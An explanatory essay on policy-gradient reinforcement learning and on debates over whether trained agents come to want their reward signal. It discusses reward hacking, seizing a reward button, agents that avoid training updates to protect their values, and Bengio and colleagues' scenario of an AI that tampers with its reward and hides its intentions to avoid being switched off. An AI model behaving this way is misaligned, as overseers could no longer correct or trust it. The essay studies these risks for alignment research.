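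Value learning can do better here, because the agent doesn't have to commit to one function. Suppose it considers two theories. The first is that people value all smiles, and the second is that they value only unforced ones. The electrodes are worth 95 on the first theory and 0 on the second, while jokes are worth 60 on both. The agent attaches the electrodes if it gives the first theory a probability above 63%. If the second theory treats each forced smile as a harm of −1, the threshold rises to about 82%. But nobody in training had electrodes on their face, so both theories predicted every reward equally well, and training can't change the agent's probabilities. Its choice therefore depends on the probabilities it started with.

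## How updating on situations and actions teaches an agent about later consequences

The agents in those models plan because their designers programmed them to rank possible futures. In Turner's smile agent, training only changes the weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. The simplest algorithm for doing this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) notes that developers train today's language models with versions of it. REINFORCE can teach an agent to begin a joke that gets a laugh later, even if nothing inside the agent predicts the laugh, but it can also produce a network that predicts a great deal.

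### The update, step by step

Write τ for one complete episode, meaning everything that happened in it and everything the agent did. P(τ) is the probability of that episode and R(τ) is its total reward. The average total reward is then

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over every way the episode could go. The trainers want to nudge the weights in the direction that raises J fastest. This direction is the gradient of J, written ∇J.

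Nobody can list every possible episode, so the first step turns the sum into an average that the trainers can estimate by letting the agent act. The slope of log x is 1/x, which means that ∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇log P(τ), and therefore

∇J = average of R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

over the episodes that the agent actually produces.

The second step removes the world from the calculation. P(τ) is a product of the probabilities that the policy chose each action and the probabilities that the world responded as it did, for example that this person laughed at that pun. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The weights have no effect on how the world responds to a given action, so the world's terms have a gradient of zero and vanish, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, what remains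 is

∇J = average of R(τ) × [∇log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + …]

Nobody needs a theory of humour to compute this.

The formula still multiplies each action's term by the reward for the whole episode, including rewards that arrived before the action. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) shows where these earlier rewards drop out. A case with two actions shows why. Networks usually give each action a score, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the two actions have probabilities p and 1 − p, and a reward r has already arrived. If the agent takes the first action, r raises that action's logit in proportion to (1 − p)r. If it takes the second, r lowers the first action's logit in proportion to pr. The average change is proportional to p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)pr, which is zero. Past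 rewards therefore contribute only noise, and the algorithm can leave them out.

Each action is now paired with G, the return that followed it. For every action the agent took, the algorithm applies

change in weights = α G ∇log π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. When the return includes discounting, the strict derivation also shrinks the updates to later actions in an episode. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, keeps this extra factor, but it equals 1 for the first action and so makes no difference to the example below.

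This update raises the probability of an action in its situation in proportion to the return that followed, or lowers it if the return was negative. The training program uses the return to compute the update, but the network need not receive it as an input. The policy could even be a table with one row per situation. The formula neither requires nor prevents the policy from representing reward, smiles or the future, because it applies however the policy computes the probabilities.

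### A face or a joke

Suppose the person in front of the smile agent looks bored, and the agent can either pull a face or begin a joke. Pulling a face gets a faint smile and a reward of 0.3 at once, then nothing. Beginning a joke gets a reward of 0 at first, but the punchline gets a full smile and a reward of 1 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling a face has a return of 0.3 and beginning a joke has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

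For a policy of this form, Van Roy's notes give the change in the chosen action's logit as the learning rate, times one minus the action's probability, times the return. From even odds and with a learning rate of 0.1, the changes are

- pulling a face: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.015
- beginning the joke: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.045

The logit of the other action falls by the same amount. A single face therefore raises the probability of faces from 50% to about 50.7%, while a single joke raises the probability of jokes from 50% to about 52.2%. The agent tries both about equally often at first, so jokes become more likely overall. By a rough calculation, it will choose the joke nine times out of ten after about 110 encounters with bored people.

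The finished network might contain only a link between bored faces and opening lines, and it would still behave as if it were looking ahead.

With a discount factor of 0, the return of the opening line is 0, so its logit doesn't change when the agent says it. Each time the agent makes a face, the logit for faces still rises by 0.015 and the logit for jokes falls by 0.015, so the agent gradually stops telling jokes. Training favors neither action at a discount factor of 0.3, and favors the joke above that.

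A positive reward can also make an action less likely. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return so far, before they apply the update. Van Roy shows why with two actions that succeed 96% and 94% of the time. Without a baseline, almost every attempt raises the probability of whatever the agent just did, and the policy wanders between the two. With a running average as the baseline, it settles on the better action. In the joke example, the average return from even odds is 0.6. Once the trainers subtract it, the face has an adjusted return of −0.3 and its logit falls by 0.015, even though the person smiled and the reward was positive. On average, updates with and without a baseline push the policy in the same direction. The reward sets the direction and size of a change to the policy, relative to the baseline the trainers picked, and shouldn't be read as a statement to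 the agent of how good a faint smile is.

The update can also credit only actions the agent takes. If the policy gave the joke a probability of one in a thousand instead of a half, the average update towards telling jokes would be about 250 times smaller. If the agent never told jokes, it would get no laughs to learn from.

### Where an episode ends

Now suppose the trainers keep the discount factor at 0.9 but end the episode right after the agent's first action. The agent still delivers the punchline and the person still smiles, but both happen in the next episode. The sum in Siboni's derivation runs only to the last step of the episode, so it leaves out the smile. The opening line therefore has a return of 0, and its logit changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0.

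| Training | Return of the face | Return of the opening line | Change in the face's logit when chosen | Change in the opening line's logit when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.9, smile inside the episode | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Discount 0, smile inside the episode | 0.3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Discount 0.9, smile after the episode | 0.3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |

Discounting gives an action less credit for consequences that come later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a smile ten steps later counts 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, and a smile fifty steps later counts 0.005 times as much. An action gets no credit for anything that happens after the episode ends, even with a discount factor of 1.

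*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an episode need not match a single conversation. If a language model writes an answer and then receives a separate reward for checking it, the checking is its own episode, even though both appear in one transcript. Several transcripts can also form one episode if a single reward depends on all of them.

Trainers of language models commonly give one reward at the end, such as for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Without discounting, every token in the answer has the same return, so a correct answer raises the probability of a pointless remark in the middle along with the step that solved the problem. The remark gains nothing on average, because answers without it are correct just as often, but it takes many attempts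 to distinguish it from the useful step. An older survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning*, describes assigning credit over time as the biggest problem a reinforcement-learning agent faces.

The boundary restricts which consequences can change the policy, but not what the policy computes. An agent that wanted smiles in the next century might tell the same joke tonight as an agent that wanted only tonight's smile, and the two would then receive identical updates.

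### Value iteration and the button nobody has pressed

Some theorems in reinforcement learning do guarantee a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The standard example is value iteration, which keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly recalculates each entry:

new V(s) = the largest, over all actions, of [reward now + γ × average V of the next situation]

The agent could spend five steps building an arm to hold down the reward button. With γ = 0.91, a finished arm that delivers 1 per step forever is worth about 11.1. Once the table entry for the finished arm has settled at that value, the situation one step before completion is worth 0.91 × 11.1, or about 10.1. The situations before that are worth 9.2, 8.4, 7.6 and finally 6.9, before the agent has started building. This is more than the 6.7 that telling jokes forever is worth, so value iteration arrives at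 a policy of building the arm, even if no agent has ever built one. It does so quickly, because each pass through the table multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. After 49 passes, the error is below 1% of what it was.

REINFORCE would not do this for an agent that had never touched the button. It multiplies each update by the return that followed an action the agent took, and this agent has no return from touching the button.

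Value iteration carries the distant reward back because it has a complete description of what every action leads to and updates every situation. *On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs* (2024) points out that the calculation cannot converge if it never updates some situations. An agent in the real world has no such description, but it can use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation from experience. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) states that, for these estimates to converge, the agent must visit every combination of situation and action infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Which combinations get updated therefore depends on how the agent behaves.

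No real agent can try every action in every situation infinitely many times. The smile agent would have to insult every person, smash the camera and roll off the roof, then repeat each of these forever, though some can be done only once. It would never encounter most situations. Adding a little random behaviour doesn't solve this. A common scheme has the agent act at random 10% of the time. With ten actions available, the chance of randomly picking the right one is 1% per step, so the chance of completing all five steps of the arm in a row is one in ten billion. The guarantee also applies only when the agent stores its estimates in a table. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that estimates of this kind can diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

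So these theorems can't show whether a trained agent will end up holding down its button. An agent that understands levers and buttons could predict what the arm would do without trying it. Whether it then builds the arm depends on how it evaluates the future it predicts.

### Learned forecasts and search

Many agents estimate values with a network and update the estimates as they act. They usually use temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of a situation towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. Suppose the smile agent starts with all values at zero, uses a discount of 0.9, and moves each estimate halfway to its target. On the first evening it begins a joke, and the bored person's value stays at 0 because the next situation also has a value of 0. It then delivers the punchline and gets a smile, which gives a reward of 1, so the value of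 a person waiting for a punchline rises to 0.5. On the second evening, the value of the bored person rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many evenings, the value of the bored person approaches 0.9 and that of the waiting person approaches 1, as the agent learns to predict the smile from the situations that regularly precede it.

Trainers often use such a forecast as the baseline for a policy-gradient update. They can also use it in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet, which gives the agent credit for reaching a promising situation before anybody smiles. If the trainers stop recording after ten steps, as in the cut-off described above, later smiles can still count through the estimated value of the last situation, but only if the trainers add that value instead of treating the tenth step as the true end.

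The forecast predicts reward, so an agent trained this way has at least one part that represents reward. But that part is often a separate network that the policy doesn't use to choose actions, so developers can discard it after training.

Agents that search ahead use a forecast of the outcome when choosing actions. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, has a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Before each move, the program explores many continuations using the rules of the game. It favours moves that have led to good forecasts, with a bonus for moves it has rarely examined. When it reaches a position it hasn't yet explored, it uses the network's forecast instead of playing out the rest of the game, and averages this forecast into the value of every move that led there. It then plays a move that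 the search favoured. Training afterwards moves the forecast closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the choices the search made.

AlphaZero's search ranks moves by the predicted result of the game, and a win is exactly what earns reward in training. With a long enough search, real results at the ends of games replace the forecasts, so errors in the forecasts no longer matter. Programs of this type will also give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, which they wouldn't do if they had only learned to value captures. But a search of practical length relies heavily on the learned forecast, so the program will steer towards positions that its network overrates. Its model also contains only the board and the rules, with no reward process that the program could interfere with, and disconnecting the training software wouldn't change how it plays.

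A smile agent with the same design would have the button in its model of the world. Its search would eventually reach an imagined future in which the arm presses the button while nobody is smiling. Smiles and presses always came together in training, so the value network might give this future a high score because the button is pressed or a low one because nobody is smiling. This is the same ambiguity as in Cohen and colleagues' magic box, except that it now arises in a learned forecast. Trying the arm during training would again resolve the ambiguity in favour of the button.

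### How a network can learn to plan

The older survey separates model-free methods, which learn how to act without learning a model, from model-based methods, which learn a model and derive their behaviour from it. REINFORCE and Q-learning are model-free. AlphaZero searches with a model, but its designers supplied that model as the rules of the game. These labels describe the algorithm people wrote, and a network trained by a model-free algorithm can still contain a model.

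Suppose the smile agent has to find its audience before it can tell a joke, in a building whose layout changes every evening, so a memorised route soon fails. A network that predicts where each corridor leads before it moves will reach people sooner and get higher returns. The updates then strengthen whatever computations made the good moves more likely. Looking even one corridor ahead may help enough to start this process. Instead of planning, the agent might just walk towards the noise, which could work nearly as well and be easier to learn. But Turner's agent has learned a lot from raw data before the first button press. It may already be able to predict what happens next, in which case the updates only have to connect its predictions to its choices.

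The updates don't determine what the plans aim at. A network will take the same corridor and receive the same credit whether it plans to reach people, hear laughter or get the button pressed.

The strongest case that a model-free algorithm could produce a reward-maximiser comes from meta-learning, in which training teaches a network how to learn. For example, an agent might tell jokes to an audience that likes either puns or slapstick and occasionally switches. The kind the audience likes gets a smile 80% of the time, and the other kind 20%. A network without memory can learn to tell puns, but if the trainers freeze its weights and the audience switches to slapstick, it keeps telling puns indefinitely.

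Suppose the trainers give the network a memory, feed it the record of its jokes and rewards, and train it with the same algorithm on many evenings that include switches. If it starts an evening 95% sure that the audience prefers puns, the odds are 19 to 1. A pun is four times as likely to flop if the audience prefers slapstick, so each flop divides the odds by four. They fall to 4.75, then 1.19, then 0.30, and the best policy changes to slapstick after the third flop in a row. REINFORCE can teach the network this policy because it earns more smiles. The trainers can then freeze the weights, and the network will still adapt to a new audience within a few jokes. It now runs its own learning procedure, which uses past rewards to choose actions that will bring more.

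An algorithm that represents neither reward nor the future can therefore produce a network that represents both. So the trained agent could be a reward-seeker even though REINFORCE only reinforces past actions. But the example doesn't show that it must be one. A network could behave identically by following the rule "after three flops, change the kind of joke", without estimating anything. It could also count the smiles it sees through the webcam and ignore its record of rewards. The simple rule would work less well on broader tasks. If somebody told the agent beforehand that tonight's audience hates puns, only a network that could use that information would switch before the first flop.

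Long returns can teach an agent to investigate what earns reward as well as to collect it. If the agent tries slapstick to find out whether people like it, it often gets one less smile now but more later in the evening. With a discount factor of 0, those later smiles would not reinforce the experiment.

The reverse also happens. AlphaZero's training pulls the network's first guess towards what the search found, so the network learns to suggest moves immediately that once took a lot of calculation to find. An agent may plan a great deal while learning a task and hardly at all once it has learned it.

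### Rewarding approval instead of the outcome

So far, the person has waited for something funny to happen and then pressed the button. She could instead reward an action immediately, in proportion to how good she expects its effects to be. If she hears the opening line and expects a good laugh, she gives it a reward of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0, the opening line's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045, the same amount as when the agent learned from the smile with a discount factor of 0.9. If her expectations are accurate, both methods teach the same jokes.

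They come apart when she is wrong, or when the effects arrive late:

| Action | What happens | Credit from the outcome (discount 0.9) | Credit from approval (discount 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke she expects to work | A smile on the next step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A joke she expects to work | Nobody smiles | 0 | 0.9 |
| A joke she thinks is hopeless | A smile on the next step | 0.9 | 0 |
| Planning a party for next week, which she expects to go well | Smiles after the episode ends | 0 | 0.9 |

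An agent rewarded for outcomes learns what produced smiles before the end of the episode, including tricks that nobody expected. If it ever builds the arm, the first step of construction gets credit for every later press. An agent rewarded by approval instead learns what the person believed would work. It gets credit for starting the arm only if she fails to see what the arm is for, although an action that immediately seized the approval process would still be rewarded. It can also learn to do things whose benefits come after the episode ends, such as planning the party, because she can approve actions for benefits that the return doesn't count. However, it can't learn to make use of consequences she didn't foresee. Approval also doesn't determine whether the agent learns to predict how parties turn out or only what she will approve.

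Approval becomes dangerous if designers turn it into a reward for being in a promising situation and then have the agent maximise the total over time. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates this with an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary situation with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, and then a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the ordinary situation for a long wait. If M is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, an agent that keeps going for the goal earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose someone knows that the stepping stone leads to the goal and so changes the stepping stone's reward to M/20, which is 5. Going for the goal now earns about 1.03 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. Under the original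 rewards, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

This happened in a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and a reward model learned from their choices. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. According to Van Roy, people's choices partly reflected what they expected to happen next, while the reward model was trained as if those choices depended only on the clips themselves. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed explaining each choice by the rewards within the clip plus the value of the situation in which it ends, and learning the two separately.

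Designers who reward progress can also penalize the agent for losing it. The 2024 overview describes a soccer agent that might learn to touch the ball repeatedly because each touch earns a bonus. Designers can instead give every situation a fixed score and make the bonus γ times the score of the new situation minus the score of the old one. The agent then gains nothing overall by moving back and forth, and the best policy stays the same.

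A person can also avoid the stepping-stone trap by judging each action on its own. She approves of stepping onto the stone but disapproves of staying there. With a discount factor of 0, the agent can't offset her disapproval with approval it expects later. Redwood Research discusses a hybrid that adds an approval term to each action's return, so that trainers can adjust the credit for each action separately. The essay suggests that this might produce an agent that cares only about the return on its present action, and that trainers could then set the term to zero for real work, so that each action has the same return as the whole episode.

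## Arguments over whether training produces an agent that wants reward

Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely when a high return followed it, whatever the network was computing when it chose that action. In 2022 Turner argued from this that a trained agent would probably not want its reward, or at least not above everything else. He counted an agent as wanting reward if it would reliably skip the task to get the reward rather than do the task and get no reward. Many people at the time were predicting that such agents would cause disaster. He thought they assumed agents would want reward because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal.

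### The trash-collecting robot

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. To put it there, the robot's network has to detect trash, keep track of the can and move an arm. The network might contain something like a rule to grab trash when it appears in the middle of the robot's view. Each press strengthens the computations that produced the successful action, which in this robot were about trash and not the button.

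Later the robot learns how the button works. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" here with a description of what a press does, which is update the network. The robot can predict that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again. But its decisions still come from computations about trash, and it can also predict that a robot that kept pressing the button would leave trash on the floor, so pressing is a bad plan by its current standard. Turner expected agents with most other goals to reject the button too, because almost any goal suffers if the agent stops pursuing it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the argument, added that the robot might still seize the button to stop people from changing its goals.

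If the robot bumps into the button while exploring, before it understands anything, the press strengthens its tendency to bump into buttons. Turner accepted this and recommended keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. He also expected agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value. He made an exception for AIXI and similar planners, whose designers build in an explicit search for reward.

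But an early robot might think "if I put this away, I'll get a reward", and the press would strengthen that thought too. Turner replied in 2022 that if the robot trained in a blue room, the press would equally strengthen the thought "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", and he saw no more reason to expect one thought than the other. He later gave up this answer.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, and that training doesn't find the best possible policy. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, the rule "choose the action I expect to be rewarded" will tend to earn more reward than the rule "try to do the task". Training moves the network towards whatever earns more reward, so he expected the first rule to replace the second over time. He thought this was a strong reason to expect reward-seeking,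 even without a detailed account of how it would arise.

The advantage doesn't have to be large. Suppose the person presses the button for only 90% of the trash the robot puts away, because she is sometimes looking elsewhere. If the robot waits until she is watching, it gets a press 95% of the time. We can treat these as two actions, with even odds at first and a learning rate of 0.1, as in the example of the face and the joke. By the same rough calculation, the robot will wait for her nine times out of ten after about 1,300 pieces of trash, which is still a short training run. If she never misses anything, both methods get the same reward and the updates favour neither.

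A robot could also learn to wait for her as one more habit, without thinking about reward. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when there are many different mismatches between reward and task, including new ones, since a general rule about reward covers them all. He thought ordinary training would contain plenty of mismatches. People who rate an agent's answers make mistakes, and the agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will like.

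Christiano also asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, represents the meanings of words. If training could only strengthen what was already in the network, GPT-3 should have learned only which words tend to occur together. Turner accepted part of this and revised his essay to say that reward can shape new computations as well as strengthen old ones. But he thought training with reward differed from GPT-3's training, which gives the network the correct word. A robot rewarded for leaving a maze has to tell exits from walls to choose the right move, so training has to build some representation of the maze. But the robot can find the exit without representing the computer memory that holds its reward.

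That argument works for a maze with an exact reward, but it is less convincing when a person gives the reward, because representing her attention and her mistakes helps the robot earn more. Christiano called perfect agreement between reward and task an extremely strong condition. But trainers often also influence the network with penalties, for example to keep it close to an earlier version of itself. In the trash example, a penalty of more than 0.05 per piece of trash on the computations needed to track the person's attention would outweigh the advantage of waiting for her.

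### The constant companions of reward

Turner's main answer to the argument from selection was that training never selects for reward alone. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training that selects for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. Agents with any of these motives take the same actions and receive the same updates. The trash robot's possible motives come apart only outside its training:

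| What the robot wants | During training | Somebody cuts the button's wire | Somebody offers to press the button for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash in the can | Puts trash away | Carries on | Ignores the offer |
| The button pressed | Puts trash away | Carries on as long as this gets presses | Accepts |
| A high reward signal | Puts trash away | Tries to mend the wire | Accepts |

Knowing that training selected an agent for reward therefore isn't enough to infer whether it wants reward or wants trash in the can. If the data fit both motives, which one the agent learns depends on what the network was already computing, what it finds easy to learn and what it happens to learn first.

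Reward does have an advantage over most of its proxies, because they don't always coincide with it. If trash ends up in the can in 99% of rewarded episodes, then in a million rewarded episodes the robot gets its reward some other way 10,000 times. Each of those 10,000 episodes favours an agent that tracks reward over one that tracks trash in the can.

Turner himself pointed out that varied training may have a similar effect. If the robot also has to solve mazes and write sonnets, only mazes reinforce its computations about mazes, while every task could reinforce its computations about reward. With a hundred equally common tasks, the computations about reward could receive a hundred times as many updates as those for any one task. Turner replied that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do all hundred tasks, and that wanting reward is only one motive that would lead an agent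 to do them. But one motive might be easier for a network to learn than a hundred, and nobody can reliably predict what a network will learn easily.

"Reward" also stands for several things that always occur together: the button, the wire, the program that reads the wire, the register in memory that stores the number, and the change to the network's weights. One critic of Turner's argument said that a trained policy can't want reward as such, because it can only have preferences about facts in the world, such as whether a particular register holds a large number. The policy could even keep caring about that register after someone disconnected it from the training algorithm. The critic still thought tampering was likely if the training algorithm is powerful enough, because the policies that tamper score highest.

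### Raspberries and blueberries

An agent can learn from exceptions only if it encounters them, and a capable agent partly controls what it encounters. In Turner's example, an agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry and has come to want raspberries. It then faces a maze containing a blueberry that would give a reward of 100. It knows enough about its training to predict that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that looks for blueberries. Turner argued that it could stay out of the maze, since the algorithm can't update on a blueberry that the agent never eats.

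Suppose the agent expects to eat one berry a day for another 50 days, and the maze offers a new blueberry every day.

| Plan | Raspberries | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out and pick raspberries | 50 | 50 |
| Enter the maze and become a blueberry-seeker | 0 | 5,000 |

A planner that ranks futures by raspberries stays out, and one that ranks them by reward goes in.

Another participant objected that Turner had imagined a bizarre combination of abilities. An agent that can predict how a reward will change it must already have predicted the reward, the critic argued, and any sensible planner would then go and get it. The critic bet that EfficientZero, for example, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, would take the blueberry.

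Turner's defenders replied that an agent can predict a reward without using it to rank possible futures. Like AlphaZero, the raspberry-picker would use a learned value function to evaluate the states where its imagined paths end. It would learn that function from its experience with raspberries, so the function may assign a low value to a future without them even when the agent's model predicts a large reward there.

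The critic answered that EfficientZero also has a learned value function, and that it improves by raising the value of plans that its planning finds lead to large rewards. If it avoided every prospect that would change its values, it would never learn.

This disagreement is partly about how the agent evaluates the futures it imagines. EfficientZero adds the rewards it predicts along an imagined path to the learned value of the position at the end, so a predicted reward of 100 counts directly. An agent that judges the imagined future only by its learned values could stay out of the maze. Policy-gradient training doesn't specify either method, so the example shows that an agent could protect its liking for raspberries, but not that training would produce such an agent.

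Such an agent would also have to be very careful. Suppose its probability of entering the maze is one in a million, and it enters once by accident. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a return of 100, a single update raises the logit for entering by about 10 and lowers the logit for staying out by the same amount. This multiplies the odds of entering by about 485 million, which raises the probability that the agent enters next time to about 99.8%. Trainers usually limit the size of each update, which would slow this change, but the update would still make entering more likely.

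Some participants also noticed an argument for the opposite behaviour, that an agent might eat the blueberry to keep its love of raspberries. If trainers compare whole policies at the end of each episode and keep the one with the highest score, an agent that loves raspberries survives by scoring well at everything, including eating blueberries. But if each experience immediately strengthens the thoughts that led to it, eating blueberries makes the agent want blueberries, so it should abstain. One commenter half-seriously suggested using both kinds of update and telling the agent which kind applied to each episode. If the agent consistently scored higher when whole policies were compared, that would reveal that it was reasoning about its training.

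*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests part of this dispute with agents that can reject an update that would make their behavior worse by their current values. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the experience and one without it. It then scores both policies using the original agent's forecasts of reward and value. If including the experience gives the lower score, the program discards it.

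In one grid world, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but another cell gives a reward of 5 each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary learner repeatedly collects this reward, moving the box down in the process. The modified agent rejects the experiences that would teach it to do this. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the ordinary learners pursued the unintended reward, while the modified agents did about as well as agents trained on the true objective.

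The results also show that an agent guarding its values can still improve. In a version of the box world where collecting the extra reward didn't interfere with moving the box, the modified agent accepted every experience and learned the best policy. But the designers had added the veto deliberately, and the learners without it behaved as the critic predicted. The modified agents also needed initial data without any hacks, so that their forecasts of reward reflected the intended task. In a world where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the veto worked only because the designers supplied a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort.

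### What Turner withdrew

Turner no longer defends his answer about the blue room. He had pictured a robot that first learns to pick up trash and only much later finds out what reward is, but language models are trained on text about reward, reinforcement learning and cheating machines before reinforcement learning begins. A model may therefore start a task already thinking about how to get a high score, and if it gets one, the update can strengthen that thinking. Turner wrote in 2025 that he hadn't understood this three years earlier, although he had said then that he hadn't analysed what starting from a language model would change.

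The amount of training needed can depend heavily on how often the network thinks about reward at the start. Suppose again that thinking about reward raises the average return from 0.90 to 0.95. If the network starts by thinking this way in one attempt in a million, it takes about 100 million attempts for the updates to raise this to half of attempts. If it starts at one in a hundred, it takes about 11,000. In both cases the thinking has to affect what the network does, because an update changes only weights that affected the probability of the action.

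Like a language model, the smile agent may already have thoughts about reward before the button is first pressed, if the raw data it started from covered reinforcement learning. The first press could then strengthen those thoughts.

Turner gives two more reasons why he now finds reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Models are trained on claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and they might come to behave like the AIs described. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

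But he still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions in realistic training don't represent goals. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage wanting reward, will not produce a system that mainly wants its reward signal, and he has published conditions under which he would consider himself wrong. He doesn't regard models that cheat on coding tests as counterexamples, because they are gaming the specification and his argument was about wanting the signal itself.

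### Byrnes on brain-like agents

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of future AI systems that would learn much like a brain, agrees with Turner on the general point but makes a more worrying prediction about the button. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes these systems as learning throughout their lives, planning with a model of the world, and having an explicit reward function written by their programmers. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares such a system to an agent with desires and a little demon that manipulates those desires. The agent makes plans to get what it desires, which is generally something other than the highest possible reward signal.

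In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers programmers who connect the reward function to a physical button on the wall. He expects that if they set things up correctly, this will generally produce an agent that wants somebody to press the button. He compares the button to an addictive drug.

Temporal-difference learning shows how Byrnes and Turner can start from similar premises and expect different results. Suppose the trash robot can see the person's hand, and she presses the button 90% of the time after trash lands in the can. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of seeing her hand on the button approaches 1, and the value of having just dropped trash in the can approaches 0.81. If she has clearly turned away without pressing, the value is 0, even though the trash is in the can. A robot that sees the button may therefore come to want presses, while one that can't see it can predict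 reward only from the trash. What the smile agent comes to want would then depend partly on whether it usually sees the smile, the button or neither just before the reward arrives.

Byrnes doesn't expect the agent's desires to shift all the way from the button to the reward signal. In a discussion with a reader, he said that the agent would probably seize the button if it could, but wouldn't necessarily open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it. It could understand the wiring perfectly and still see this as destroying the thing it cares about. If it did try, the reward would change its values and make it want to do so again, but the values it already has determine whether it tries the first time.

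The reader thought this was very delicate, since a stupid agent would be happy with a video of somebody pressing the button, a smarter one would insist on the real button, and an even smarter one might care about the wire. Byrnes replied that continued learning solves the video problem, because no reward follows the video and the agent learns that it isn't the real thing. This is a good answer for videos but not for the wire, because short-circuiting the wire does produce a reward, so the outcome there depends entirely on the agent's reluctance to try it.

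Byrnes sets out the opposing case himself in *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, a conversation between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist imagines a machine that gives you cookies for thinking about wispy clouds. You want the cookies, so if you could safely hack the machine, you would take them and never think about clouds again. The pessimist expects the agent to grab the reward button for the same reason.

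A reader of *Reward button alignment* doubted that the agent would still desire button presses as it became more intelligent. People with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better one, and an agent might likewise reflect on its desire and change it. Byrnes expects advanced agents of this kind to have a model of their own values and to prefer to keep those values stable, even when changing them would bring more reward. That preference would protect a desire for button presses as well as it would protect a desire to clean up trash.

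### Bengio and colleagues on the correct generalisation

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent that takes reward maximisation seriously will tamper with its reward process if it can. They also argue that tampering is the only correct way for such an agent to generalise from its training.

Their argument begins with an agent that has carried out many kinds of request and received a reward each time. A simple agent might just associate reward with doing what people ask. A smarter one that understands its own computer can find a deeper explanation for its past success, which is that a particular memory location received a high value every time. It could conclude that it only needs to write to that location. This would also earn it far more reward. If carrying out requests earns a reward of 1 every hundred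 steps, writing to the memory earns 1 on every step.

An agent could tamper with its reward after training even if it never did so during training. Bengio and colleagues suppose that people watch the agent too carefully during training for tampering to work, and that it later works out from its understanding of computers and machine learning that tampering would succeed. They compare it to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish, grows into a grizzly, and realises that it can take the fish out of its trainer's hands. Because people would switch off an agent they caught tampering, Bengio and colleagues expect it to hide its intentions and keep behaving well until nobody can stop it.

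Bengio and colleagues state that after training, an agent keeps trying to maximise the reward it anticipates, even if none ever arrives. Turner disputes this premise and has criticised Bengio for treating reward maximisation as true by definition. If the premise is true, the rest of the argument is plausible, and they can draw on the work of Cohen and colleagues to argue that tampering gives the highest long-term reward. But that result concerns the best policy, which training may not find. A robot that wants trash in the can could learn everything about the memory location and still have no reason to tamper with it.

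The point about many kinds of request deserves more weight. A memory location that received a high value after every success explains the agent's rewards better than any one task does. But the successes also had other things in common. Each time, the agent did what somebody asked, and its weights changed.

The bear is a weaker analogy because it wanted fish before anyone trained it, whereas a new network has no prior interest in the contents of a memory location. The bear also takes the fish, which it can see and smell, rather than manipulating the brain activity that the fish causes. It therefore resembles Byrnes's agent, which seizes the button, more than an agent that overwrites its own memory.

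## Arguments over whether the agent would pursue smiles over the long run

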